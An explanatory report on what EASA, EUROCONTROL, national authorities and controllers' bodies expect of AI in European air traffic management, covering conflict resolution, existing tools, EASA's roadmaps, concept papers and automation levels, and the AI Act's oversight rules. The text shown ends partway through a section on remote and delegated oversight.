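# What European regulators and air traffic controllers' organisations expect of AI in air traffic management

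## Who controls air traffic, and who sets the rules?

Air traffic management (ATM) covers the services that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. The most familiar is air traffic control, in which licensed controllers tell pilots when to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Each such instruction or permission is called a clearance. Tower controllers manage traffic on the runways. Approach controllers guide arriving flights towards the runways and departing flights away from them. En-route controllers handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the start of the descent, usually from a large centre that may be far from any airport.

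Developers now want to give some of this work to software that can learn or plan. European regulators and controllers' organisations have set out what they would expect of such software before it takes on that work. Many of those expectations come directly from how controllers work today.

### The work of an en-route controller

An air navigation service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in an airspace, divides that airspace into sectors. According to *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, a controller's licence lists the sectors that person may work, and two controllers normally share a sector. The executive controller talks to pilots by radio and issues clearances. The planner controller works mostly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each flight will cross the boundary. According to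 SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, neither outranks the other unless local procedures provide for it, and each tries to check the other's work for slips. Sometimes one person does both jobs.

They repeat the same routine for an hour or two, until their next break. The controller scans the traffic, giving each aircraft a second or two and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. If the controller finds a problem, the pair make a plan, and the executive carries it out by issuing clearances and checking that the crews comply. A flight that cruises straight through with no other aircraft in its way may need only two radio exchanges, one when it checks in and one when the controller hands it to the next sector.

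In SKYbrary's worked example of this planning, a flight is due to enter the sector at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet) and wants level 400. The planner sees that another aircraft at level 400 will leave the sector over the same point, so chooses 380 as the exit level. A third aircraft will cross the route at 360, so the planner advises the executive to stop the climb at 340 for now. A few minutes later the executive notices that the flight is climbing fast enough to get above the crossing traffic in time, discusses it with the planner, asks the pilot whether the climb rate will hold, and clears the flight to 380. Later the planner telephones the next sector for permission to send the flight on a more direct route, which allows it to reach 400 early. No single step is difficult, but much of the skill lies in revising a sound plan when a better one appears and getting the agreement of a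 colleague, a pilot and the next sector.

### One conflict, worked through

Controllers must keep every pair of aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum, either horizontally or vertically. Where radar or similar surveillance covers the airspace, the usual horizontal minimum is 5 nautical miles (NM). The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet at the altitudes where most airliners cruise. National authorities base these values on rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, and may reduce the horizontal minimum to 3 NM where the surveillance is good enough, as SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* sets out. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break the minimum if nobody acts.

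Take an example from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*. Two aircraft fly level at the same height towards a point where their tracks cross. Aircraft A is 100 NM from that point and flies at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour), so it will arrive in 15 minutes. Aircraft B is 20 NM further out, which looks comfortable, but it flies at 460 knots. The formula in SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives the distance D that B still has to cover when A reaches the crossing:

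D = (D₂ − D₁) + (V₁ − V₂) × t₁

D₁ and D₂ are the distances of A and B from the crossing, V₁ and V₂ are their speeds, and t₁ is the time A needs to reach the crossing. Here D = (120 − 100) + (400 − 460) × 0.25 = 5 NM.

That is not enough, because the aircraft keep getting closer for a short while after A has passed the crossing, as B is still flying towards it. How much separation they lose depends on the angle between the tracks. If the tracks meet at a right angle, the closest approach in this example is about 3.3 NM, well below the minimum. For two aircraft at equal speed, SKYbrary's rule of thumb is that a controller needs 7.2 NM at a right-angled crossing to end up with 5 NM, and 20 NM when the tracks meet nearly head-on at 150 degrees.

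One remedy is for the executive to clear B to descend 1,000 feet, wait until the two aircraft have passed, and then let B climb back. If the tracks merged instead of crossing, B would normally need to move 2,000 feet, because the level in between is assigned to traffic going the other way.

The other common remedy is a turn, which controllers call a vector. Turning B by 5 degrees towards A's current position moves the crossing point closer to A, so A gets through sooner and B passes further behind. If the tracks are at right angles and B holds the new heading, the turn increases the closest approach from 3.3 NM to about 11 NM. A turn this early adds little to B's flight. If the problem were found only five minutes before the crossing, B would need a sharper turn.

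Every way of resolving a conflict between aircraft has drawbacks, and SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* lists several. A free level may not be available, and flying at a lower one burns more fuel. A turn usually adds distance. Speed control disturbs the flight least but takes time to work, so the controller has to keep checking it. A shortcut that resolves one conflict can create another with a third aircraft. Wind and climbing aircraft make predictions less accurate, so controllers add a buffer to the minimum separation.

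### The software controllers already use

Controllers get help with most of this arithmetic. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* compares three kinds of conflict warning, which differ mainly in how far in advance they come.

| Tool | Look-ahead time | Main input | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) | 1–2 minutes | Surveillance data | Safety net: a breach of separation is imminent |
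| Tactical Controller Tool (TCT) | Up to 5–8 minutes | Surveillance data, flight plans or both | Checking whether a clearance keeps aircraft apart |
| Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD) | Up to 20–30 minutes | Flight plans and the clearances that controllers enter | Planning ahead |

The longer-range tools rely on trajectory prediction, a calculation of where each aircraft will be minute by minute. NATS, which runs en-route control in the United Kingdom, has used a set of these tools, called iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre since the end of 2011, and says they predict up to 18 minutes ahead. The predictions use radar, weather data, the controller's own entries and a model of how aircraft behave. NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015) describes how a controller can try out a change of level, heading or speed on the screen and see the predicted separation before saying anything to the pilot. Controllers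 call this a what-if probe.

Engineers have specified how tools of this kind get from input to output. The software projects each aircraft forward by explicit rules, measures the gaps between aircraft and compares them with a threshold. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that traditional medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) uses a single predicted path per aircraft and leaves out the uncertainty in it. That is a real weakness, but controllers can learn about such limits beforehand and work around them. SKYbrary's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)* warns that MTCD will probably be misleading when nobody has updated the trajectory, and TCT when an aircraft is about to turn or change speed markedly.

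The distinction that matters to regulators is between software whose behaviour engineers specified in advance and software that learned its behaviour from data or composes its own plan for a whole sector. Giving advice does not separate new software from old, because some TCT installations already suggest a turn, in degrees, for a named aircraft.

### Why providers want more, and what researchers offer

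Fink (2026) reported in *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen* that Europe averaged a record 35,959 flights a day between June and August 2026, 2.4% more than in the previous summer. Delays from flow management, the practice of holding flights back when the airspace or airport ahead is full, fell by 17% to 3.3 minutes per flight. But shortages of capacity and staff in air traffic control caused 49% of the en-route part of that delay, more than thunderstorms did. Controllers' associations from across Europe also reported staffing shortages and an ageing workforce when they met in Bologna in October 2025, according to IFATCA, their international federation.

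SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* estimates that a package of existing kinds of tool raises en-route controllers' productivity by only 1.6% to 5.6%. Spain's ENAIRE does not see technology as a substitute for recruitment. In CANSO's *Building the controllers of the next decade* (2026), it maintains that no technology adds a single flight without trained controllers in the room.

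Researchers have built agents, software that chooses or proposes instructions to aircraft. An agent can be made by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent receives a description of the traffic and picks an action, such as a 5-degree left turn for one aircraft. The simulator then moves the traffic on and returns a number called the reward. Designers decide how the reward is calculated, for example with a large penalty whenever two aircraft come too close and a small one for every extra mile flown. Over many simulated flights, a training algorithm adjusts the agent, typically a neural network with a very large number of numerical settings, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The trained agent goes directly from a description of the traffic to an instruction. Nobody wrote the rule by which it turns one aircraft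 and not another, and that rule is hard to recover from the settings. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives this opacity as a main obstacle to using such agents. It adds that they often produce a stream of tiny corrections to heading and speed, which would overload pilots and does not suit control by voice.

A planning-based agent works out each answer from scratch. It starts with a candidate plan for each aircraft, simulates the traffic forward, and looks for places where separation fails. When it finds one, it changes part of a plan and simulates again, going back to try something else if the change causes new problems. The what-if probe in iFACTS already does the checking, but the controller supplies the candidate plans. Automating the search as well is a large step because each aircraft in the sector has 72 possible headings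 in 5-degree steps and about 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, and the combinations multiply quickly. Designers therefore restrict what the agent may try. Kent and colleagues' own proposal, Agent Mallard, picks from a list of manoeuvres based on controllers' expertise and tests each one in a digital twin, a simulation of a real airspace that its builders check against operational data. A person can follow such a search step by step, but the quality of its results still depends on the simulation and the list.

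### Regulators, providers and research bodies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU's aviation safety regulator. It drafts common rules, which the European Commission adopts as law, and publishes its own guidance, including some on AI. It covers the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. National authorities do most of the everyday supervision. They license controllers, and certify and inspect most service providers.

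EUROCONTROL is an intergovernmental organisation with more than 40 member states, several of them outside the EU. Despite its name, it is mostly not a regulator. As manager of the European network, it compares airlines' planned flights with the number each sector can take, and delays some when there are too many. It also runs a control centre at Maastricht, which handled 842,259 flights between May and September 2026 (Orban, 2026, *EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*). In that role it is a service provider with its own controllers, like NATS, ENAIRE or France's DSNA.

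The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, EUROCONTROL and the industry, funds and steers ATM research. It cannot approve a system for live use, but its projects show where the industry wants to go. One of them, HAVEN, which the manufacturer Thales coordinates, aims to build AI modules that detect and resolve conflicts, along with a "digital ATCO" (air traffic control officer) that would carry out routine tasks by itself while humans keep the critical decisions. According to sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), the three-year project should end with a demonstration in a relevant environment, which is some way short of operational service. The French, Austrian, Irish and Hungarian providers are among the partners, so they are helping to develop technology that they would later have to show is safe.

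### Who speaks for controllers

Not all controllers' organisations are unions, though writers often call them that. IFATCA, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, is a worldwide federation of professional associations. It deals with how the job works and how to do it safely. According to IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026), the group's members include representatives to EASA and to SESAR, and the federation takes part in two SESAR research projects.

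ATCEUC, the Air Traffic Controllers European Unions Coordination, brings together controllers' trade unions. It deals mainly with employment and the economics of the service. In April, for example, ATCEUC (2026) discussed the EU's performance scheme for service providers with the chairman of the body that reviews it. ETF, the European Transport Workers' Federation, is a much broader union body, with members in railways, ports and road haulage as well as ATM, where it represents technical and other staff alongside controllers. Demands from ATCEUC or ETF about rosters or job security are backed by collective bargaining, while IFATCA's influence rests on professional expertise.

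### The United Kingdom's separate position

The United Kingdom left the EASA system at the end of 2020 but remains a member of EUROCONTROL. Its own Civil Aviation Authority now regulates aviation safety there. Important experiments with agents come from Britain, many through Project Bluebird, a research programme that brings together NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Kent and colleagues, who work at those three institutions, test Agent Mallard in the project's digital twin. If NATS wanted to put such an agent into service over England, the Civil Aviation Authority would oversee the change, and EASA would have no formal role.

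## What has EASA published on AI, and is it binding?

Since 2020 EASA has published two AI roadmaps, two editions of a concept paper and a draft of a third, and one formal proposal for rules. None of these yet binds air navigation service providers. Providers must follow the general ATM regulations, which cover any equipment that controllers use and make no special provision for software that learns. A provider that wants to use such software therefore has strict duties to meet, but EASA is still working out what evidence would show that it has met them.

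### What counts as law

The Basic Regulation (Regulation 2018/1139) is at the top of European aviation law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2018. EASA drafts more detailed regulations under it, and the Commission adopts them. All of these regulations are binding.

EASA does adopt several kinds of document by itself that are less binding than regulations. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) describe one way to satisfy a regulation. An organisation may choose another way, but it then has to convince its authority that the alternative works, which is usually harder than following the AMC. Guidance material explains what a rule means. Detailed specifications are technical standards that are not generally binding, but a manufacturer that wants a certificate has to meet the ones EASA selects for its product. Concept papers are not part of this system. EASA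 uses them to explore publicly what it may later require.

| Document | Who adopts it | Legal force | State of play on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Parliament and governments, or the Commission | Binding | The EU AI Act; no aviation regulation specific to AI yet |
| Detailed specifications | EASA | Binding on an applicant once EASA selects them for its product | Proposed in November 2025 |
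| AMC | EASA | Optional, but authorities accept it as showing compliance | In preparation |
| Guidance material | EASA | Explanatory | In preparation |
| Concept paper | EASA | None | Two issues, and a third in draft |
| Industry standard | Standards bodies | None by itself; AMC may refer to it | ED-324, still emerging |

### From the first roadmap to the third concept paper

EASA published *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* in February 2020 (EASA, 2020). The roadmap concentrated on machine learning because engineers normally check aviation software by tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement, and this is much harder when a model gets its behaviour from data and training. EASA planned four strands of work: an analysis of whether the system deserves trust, evidence about how it learned, explainability, and measures against the remaining risk. It also sorted AI into three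 levels, according to how much the human hands over.

Some of what EASA wrote then applies directly to agents for air traffic control. It warned that reinforcement learning may produce less predictable behaviour than supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It also judged software that keeps learning in service incompatible with current certification processes.

The first concept paper followed in December 2021. It gave developers objectives, but only for Level 1, where the software assists a person. EASA wanted the paper to show applicants early what the agency might expect and to provide a basis for the higher levels.

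EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the scope beyond machine learning to include symbolic AI (which draws inferences from explicit logic or stored knowledge), statistical methods, and combinations of these approaches. It did so because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. The roadmap also mentioned that research groups, companies and service providers were looking at reinforcement learning for detecting and resolving conflicts.

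It is less clear where an agent that searches over plans belongs in this scheme. In 2023 EASA classed search and optimisation as statistical methods. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide deck by Waller, who represents the agency in Southeast Asia, puts them in the logic- and knowledge-based group instead. A planning-based agent therefore now seems to count as symbolic AI, though the slides do not settle how EASA would treat a particular product.

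Most later work builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper, published on 6 March 2024. It refined the Level 1 objectives and added Level 2, where software may take decisions and act automatically under human oversight. It still covered only machine learning. Its two worked examples from ATM are a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, and a system that helps controllers space arrivals at a runway; neither manages the traffic in a whole sector.

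Issue 02 says its objectives are usable but are not "definitive or detailed guidance", and that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Until rules or AMC exist, developers and authorities may use the paper to prepare an approval. The paper has no general legal force, but when a company applies to certify an aircraft system, EASA can bring the paper's content into the documents for that project, and that content can then determine what the company has to prove. In April 2022, EASA also published a special condition on the trustworthiness of machine learning. Special conditions are requirements that EASA adds when the existing specifications do not cover a novel design.

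EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA describes it as the last concept paper under the 2023 roadmap. It is a larger step for ATM research than the earlier issues, because none of them set out objectives for reinforcement learning or symbolic AI. It is no more binding than they are. Its disclaimer, as quoted in the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), has the same wording as Issue 02's. EASA still called it a proposed issue in September 2026.

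### The forecasts and what happened

Both roadmaps gave dates for EASA's own guidance and for the approvals that industry expected.

| Milestone | 2020 roadmap | 2023 roadmap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Level 1 guidance | 2021 | Already out | Published December 2021 |
| First Level 2 guidance | 2022 | 2023 | Draft February 2023, Issue 02 March 2024 |
| First Level 3 guidance | 2024 | 2025 | Draft June 2026 |
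| Final guidance, Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 | Proposed rules await EASA's response to comments |
| First approvals | 2025 | 2025, for Level 1 | Some AI in live ATM use, mostly for prediction and support |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | 2035 | Not due |
| Automated conflict resolution | No date | 2035 | Not due |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | 2050 or later | Not due |

EASA's guidance has run a year or two behind the 2020 plan, which is a short delay for a regulator working on a new technology. The industry's expected dates slipped further between the two roadmaps, by five years for single-pilot airliners and by at least fifteen for autonomous ones.

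It is harder to say whether the forecast of first approvals in 2025 came true. EASA reported as early as 2023 that controllers and the staff who manage traffic flow were using AI-enabled assistants in operations. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, reports that organisations including Austria's provider, Austro Control, described moving prototypes from simulation into live airport and airspace operations. If operational use is the measure, the forecast was, if anything, late. But EASA (2026) named no approved AI system when it summarised its work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September, though this is weak evidence because the summary was about policy. "Approval" also has no single clear meaning in ATM, where a national authority can accept a change at one control centre without issuing anything like the public certificate that a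 new aircraft type receives.

The most important date for agents in EASA's 2023 roadmap is 2035. The roadmap gives automated conflict detection and resolution, at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3, as an example of what authorities might first approve around then, and uses the term "virtual co-controllers". EASA described the date as a prediction based on what the main companies had told it, not a formal target. Others have since treated it as firmer. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, presents 2035 as the earliest year in which EASA expects any such approval. The roadmap does not prevent developers from applying sooner.

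### What the AI Act changes in aviation

Much of the pressure to turn guidance into rules comes from outside aviation. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in every industry. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but it applies to aviation indirectly.

Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation but places no duty on the companies that build or operate aviation software. The Commission must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. Safety components include parts whose failure would endanger people, so a tool that shows controllers how to keep aircraft apart would very likely count as one.

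In its 2023 roadmap, EASA expected the draft Act's version of this article to affect rules on airworthiness, ATM and air navigation services, and unmanned aircraft. The version that became law in 2024 covers all three, and for ATM it amends Articles 43 and 47 of the Basic Regulation. Aerodromes were left to EASA's own initiative.

The requirements are those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. A high-risk system needs:

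- risk management throughout its life
- controls on the quality of its data
- technical documentation and automatic logs
- clear information for the people who use it
- effective human oversight
- suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Aviation regulators already ask for most of this in some form. The data controls are the newest part, because conventional ATM software does not learn from data.

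"Take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply", so the Commission can adapt the Act's requirements to aviation and does not have to adopt its separate conformity assessment procedures. The requirements also do not apply to a conflict-resolution tool through Article 108 until the Commission writes them into an aviation rule.

For the same reason, the argument over the Act's timetable has little direct effect on ATM. The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the general approach on that package, which is the member states' negotiating position. Those dates apply to companies that the Act regulates directly. ATM suppliers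 have to follow EASA's timetable instead, although a delay to the Act may make EASA's work less urgent.

### The first proposed rules

EASA is working to turn all this into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four parts. EASA is to write a general framework that responds to the AI Act, then AMC and guidance material to go with it. It is then to adapt the existing rules in the areas that Article 108 names, and finally those in other areas such as aerodromes. The list of texts to amend has seventeen entries, including the three main regulations on ATM services and equipment and the one on controllers' licences.

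The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for public comment on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in any branch of aviation, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. Under the terms of reference, the work is based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which did not address reinforcement learning. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also sets an initial limit on how critical an AI system's function may be and allows no learning during operation. A developer would have to retrain the model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

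The legal form has changed since EASA's 2023 roadmap, which envisaged a "Part-AI" with requirements for authorities, organisations and AI systems, supported by AMC. EASA describes the NPA as a set of detailed specifications. These are soft law, so finishing this proposal would not by itself oblige any service provider to do anything. The obligation would have to come from the second, domain-specific proposal, which is to connect the general framework to the existing regulations for ATM and other fields. The Commission would have to adopt any changes to those regulations.

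The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, where software may act automatically while a person oversees it.

EASA opened the consultation for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but comments did not close until March 2026. On 10 September Ryan found that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. The second, domain-specific proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, had not appeared by then either. Two steps therefore probably remain before an agent trained by reinforcement learning has its own rules. EASA has to settle the general framework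 and extend it to that kind of training, and the domain-specific proposal has to write the result into ATM law. The 2023 roadmap gives EASA until 2028 to complete its AI policy.

### The rules that already apply

Existing law applies to AI in air traffic management, even without AI-specific rules. For example, if a European provider wants to start using a manufacturer's trained model next year to suggest headings to en-route controllers, three regulations apply.

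Regulation 2023/1769 governs the approval of organisations that design or produce ATM equipment, so EASA would examine whether the company has the processes and competence to do the work.

EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) describes Regulation 2023/1768 as covering the certification and declaration of ATM equipment. The most demanding route, a certificate from EASA, applies to equipment that supports controller-pilot communication or helps air traffic control to separate aircraft and prevent collisions. A tool that proposes headings to resolve conflicts would very probably need this certificate. For certain other equipment, such as navigation aids and surveillance sensors, an approved design organisation may declare that the design complies. The remaining equipment needs a statement of compliance. Transitional arrangements ease these requirements in the early years.

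Regulation 2017/373 concerns the provider, and it is the one that controllers would notice. It treats people, procedures and equipment as a single "functional system". A provider that wants to change any part of that system must notify its authority, assess the safety of the change, and say how it will check afterwards that the service remains as safe as predicted. The authority decides, according to the risk, whether to review the change. If it does, the provider must wait for approval before putting the change into service. If controllers would work differently with the new tool, the assessment has to cover their procedures and training as well as the software. A retrained version of the model would be another change, so the provider would have to repeat the process.

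None of this depends on whether the software is AI. The difficulty is in proving that AI software complies. In its first roadmap, EASA said that existing ATM regulations offered an open framework for machine learning but would need adapting to particular uses, and that traditional software assurance methods did not suit learning systems. Both points still hold. A provider can lawfully apply today, but without AMC written for AI it has to build its own argument and persuade its authority case by case. Issue 02 is the obvious basis for that argument. In its September paper, EASA also recommended early, non-binding technical talks between authorities and applicants to avoid late surprises. That advice was for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, but it suits a European project equally well.

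This may be manageable for a modest tool, such as one that improves the predicted climb rate in an existing display, because the controller can compare the output with what the aircraft does. To approve an agent that composes clearances for a whole sector, an authority would have to accept far more, based on an argument for which EASA has not yet agreed a template.

### The United Kingdom and EUROCONTROL

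Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2024 its Civil Aviation Authority published five principles for AI and autonomy, which follow those in the government's 2023 white paper on AI. They cover safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. They set out what the authority will care about, but not what evidence it will want. The binding law is Britain's own version of Regulation 2017/373, which it kept when it left the EU system. NATS would therefore still have to assess a new agent as a change to its functional system. The two equipment regulations do not apply in Britain because they date from 2023, after it left.

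EUROCONTROL's contribution is the FLY AI report, a plan for encouraging the use of AI in aviation that a group of aviation organisations first published in March 2020. It has no legal force. EUROCONTROL and its partners are now rewriting it, and the revised report is due in the first quarter of 2027. At a meeting at EUROCONTROL's research centre near Paris on 12 and 13 November 2026, participants worked on the new text and compared tools already in use or being tested. According to Corry, these included software that forecasts delays or balances traffic against airspace capacity, digital assistants for controllers, and speech recognition that catches errors when pilots read back an instruction. EASA led discussions on certification with Thales and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment.

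## How much authority may an AI system have?

In its non-binding guidance, EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they divide authority between the software and its end user, who in air traffic control is normally a controller. At the highest level the published guidance covers, software issues clearances while a controller watches and can step in. Only EASA's June 2026 draft covers software with looser supervision.

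### EASA's levels

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (concept paper, Issue 02) gives the fullest definitions. They are based on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides work with information into four stages: taking it in, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Software can help with any of these stages or take it over. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other side's approval, and its levels show how much of that ability the end user keeps.

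| Level | EASA's name | What the software does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (draft Issue 03) | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision | Not affected |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps the end user take in or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the end user choose what to do | Full |
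| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically under the end user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the end user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, and alerts a person who can step in | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None |

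A developer classifies the whole system by the most it can do. That level stays fixed even if controllers normally use the system more cautiously. When the developer is in doubt, EASA expects it to assume the higher level. The level helps determine which objectives the developer has to meet. It does not measure danger, which EASA grades separately. For example, a Level 1A display that fails to show a conflict could contribute to a collision.

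EASA has changed the scheme since its first roadmap. In Issue 02, it split Level 2 into 2A and 2B and called both "human-AI teaming". It now calls Level 2 "cooperation or collaboration". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog essay on the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03, reports that the draft uses "teaming" only for 2B.

The draft also adds Level 0. EASA included this level in its September 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific regulators and attributed all four levels to the 2023 roadmap, although according to Issue 02 the roadmap has only three. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether an end user interacts directly with the software. Some background analysis tools may therefore no longer count as Level 1.

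### One conflict at every level

The crossing conflict from the first section shows what changes from one level to the next. Aircraft A and B will pass too close together unless somebody acts, and the remedy is to turn B by 5 degrees.

At **Level 0**, software uses recorded radar data to count overnight how often flights cross like this. Controllers on duty don't interact with it. They make every decision about A and B, have nothing to override, and remain responsible for the traffic.

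At **Level 1A**, the software highlights A and B on the screen and shows the predicted distance between them. The controller, who remains answerable, decides whether to act, chooses how, and gives the clearance by radio. The controller can override the software by ignoring it.

At **Level 1B**, the software proposes the turn. One suggestion is enough, because EASA counts a single suggestion that the user accepts or amends as support for a decision. The controller still decides, issues the clearance and is responsible for it. Existing tools that suggest a turn would be Level 1B if a trained model produced the suggestion.

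In one version of Level 2A, the controller accepts a proposed turn on the screen and the software sends it to the cockpit as a text message. In another, the software chooses the turn and sends it without the controller's prior approval, within a set of tasks that the provider has defined in advance. EASA requires that the controller be able to check every decision and intervene in every action, so it regards the controller as having full authority in both versions and as accountable for the result.

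EASA's text is not quite consistent about which level applies when the controller accepts the turn first. In one passage, end users carry out all actions at Level 1. A later note allows some automatic action at Level 1, but EASA also places the automatic execution of a person's decision at Level 2A. Developers should assume the higher level when in doubt, so 2A is the safer reading.

At **Level 2B**, the controller and the software share the sector. The software deals with A and B while the controller works on a busier group of flights, and they can redivide the work at any time. The software makes some decisions without approval, but the controller can intervene in every action. Issue 02 keeps the end user accountable throughout Level 2. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft makes the human "still predominantly responsible" at 2B. If that is EASA's own wording, it is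 slightly weaker than Issue 02's.

At **Level 3A**, the software finds the conflict, turns B, checks that the crew complies and later puts B back on course. The controller may be responsible for several sectors and is not following these two flights. If the software raises an alert, the controller can override its actions where safety requires.

**Level 3B.** The software does the same work, but no controller is involved and nobody can override it.

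EASA has not settled who is answerable at Level 3. In Issue 02 it expected the transfer of authority to need special treatment. In September 2026 it still listed the matter among the questions regulators should put to applicants.

Overriding is also harder in air traffic control than in a cockpit. EASA's example for Level 2A is a pilot who breaks off an automatic landing, and that pilot can act on the aircraft directly. A controller who disagrees with the turn has to contact B's crew, who may have already started it, and work out a new clearance from B's current position. If the software sends clearances without the controller's approval, the controller can override one only by issuing a second instruction. A provider could preserve a veto by having the software display each clearance for some seconds before sending it, which would add a short delay.

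### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA distinguishes Levels 2A and 2B by how the person and the software work together. In cooperation (2A), the software helps the end user reach their own goal. It follows a division of tasks fixed in advance and reports what it is doing. In collaboration (2B), the two work towards a shared goal and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go. EASA considers communication essential for collaboration but not for cooperation. Its example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that converses in ordinary language.

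Levels 2A and 2B differ in how the allocation pattern, the set of tasks the software has at a given moment, is set. The allocation scheme, the full set of tasks the software could ever receive, is fixed at both levels. At 2A, the provider might define a pattern in which the software handles every crossing between two level flights and the controller handles everything else. At 2B, the controller could hand over A and B for ten minutes and then take them back.

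Collaboration also requires shared situation awareness, meaning that the controller and the software have the same up-to-date understanding of the traffic and of what will happen next. EASA concedes that software has no awareness, only a "situation representation", and keeps the phrase for ease of reading. The requirement is still demanding in practice, because the controller has to know which flights the software is handling and what it will do with them. The software also needs a record of the controller's intentions, including anything the planner has just agreed by telephone with the next sector. If nobody enters that agreement into the system, the software's representation of the traffic will no longer match the controller's understanding.

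EASA also specifies that a task belongs to either the person or the software, never to both at once. Two human controllers also divide their work, but each tries to catch the other's mistakes. A controller who has handed a task to the software can still intervene but has less reason to follow it closely.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's general standard for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

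- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models how human oversight can stay effective, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override a system, not that a human be present. This is right about the controller's location, since the article does not require the overseer to sit at the sector's own screen. But oversight has to be effective while the system is in use, so somebody must be on duty with enough information to act.

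The article applies to ATM only through aviation rules (see the second section). The Digital Omnibus, which postpones the Act's own high-risk deadlines, is now law. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it took effect on 27 July 2026.

The duty to provide a safe stop needs particular care in air traffic control, because aircraft keep flying when the software stops. If the software fails just after turning an aircraft off its route, somebody still has to turn it back, and every other flight will continue on its last clearance. In a safe state, those clearances would probably have to keep all the aircraft apart until a controller can take over. The developer would then have to show how long that handover takes in heavy traffic.

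### Remote and delegated oversight

Levels 1 and 2 fit Article 14 fairly easily because a controller is present and can intervene in every action, but Level 3 is harder to fit because the end user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft describes two kinds of oversight, both of which EASA intends as ways of meeting Article 14. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person.

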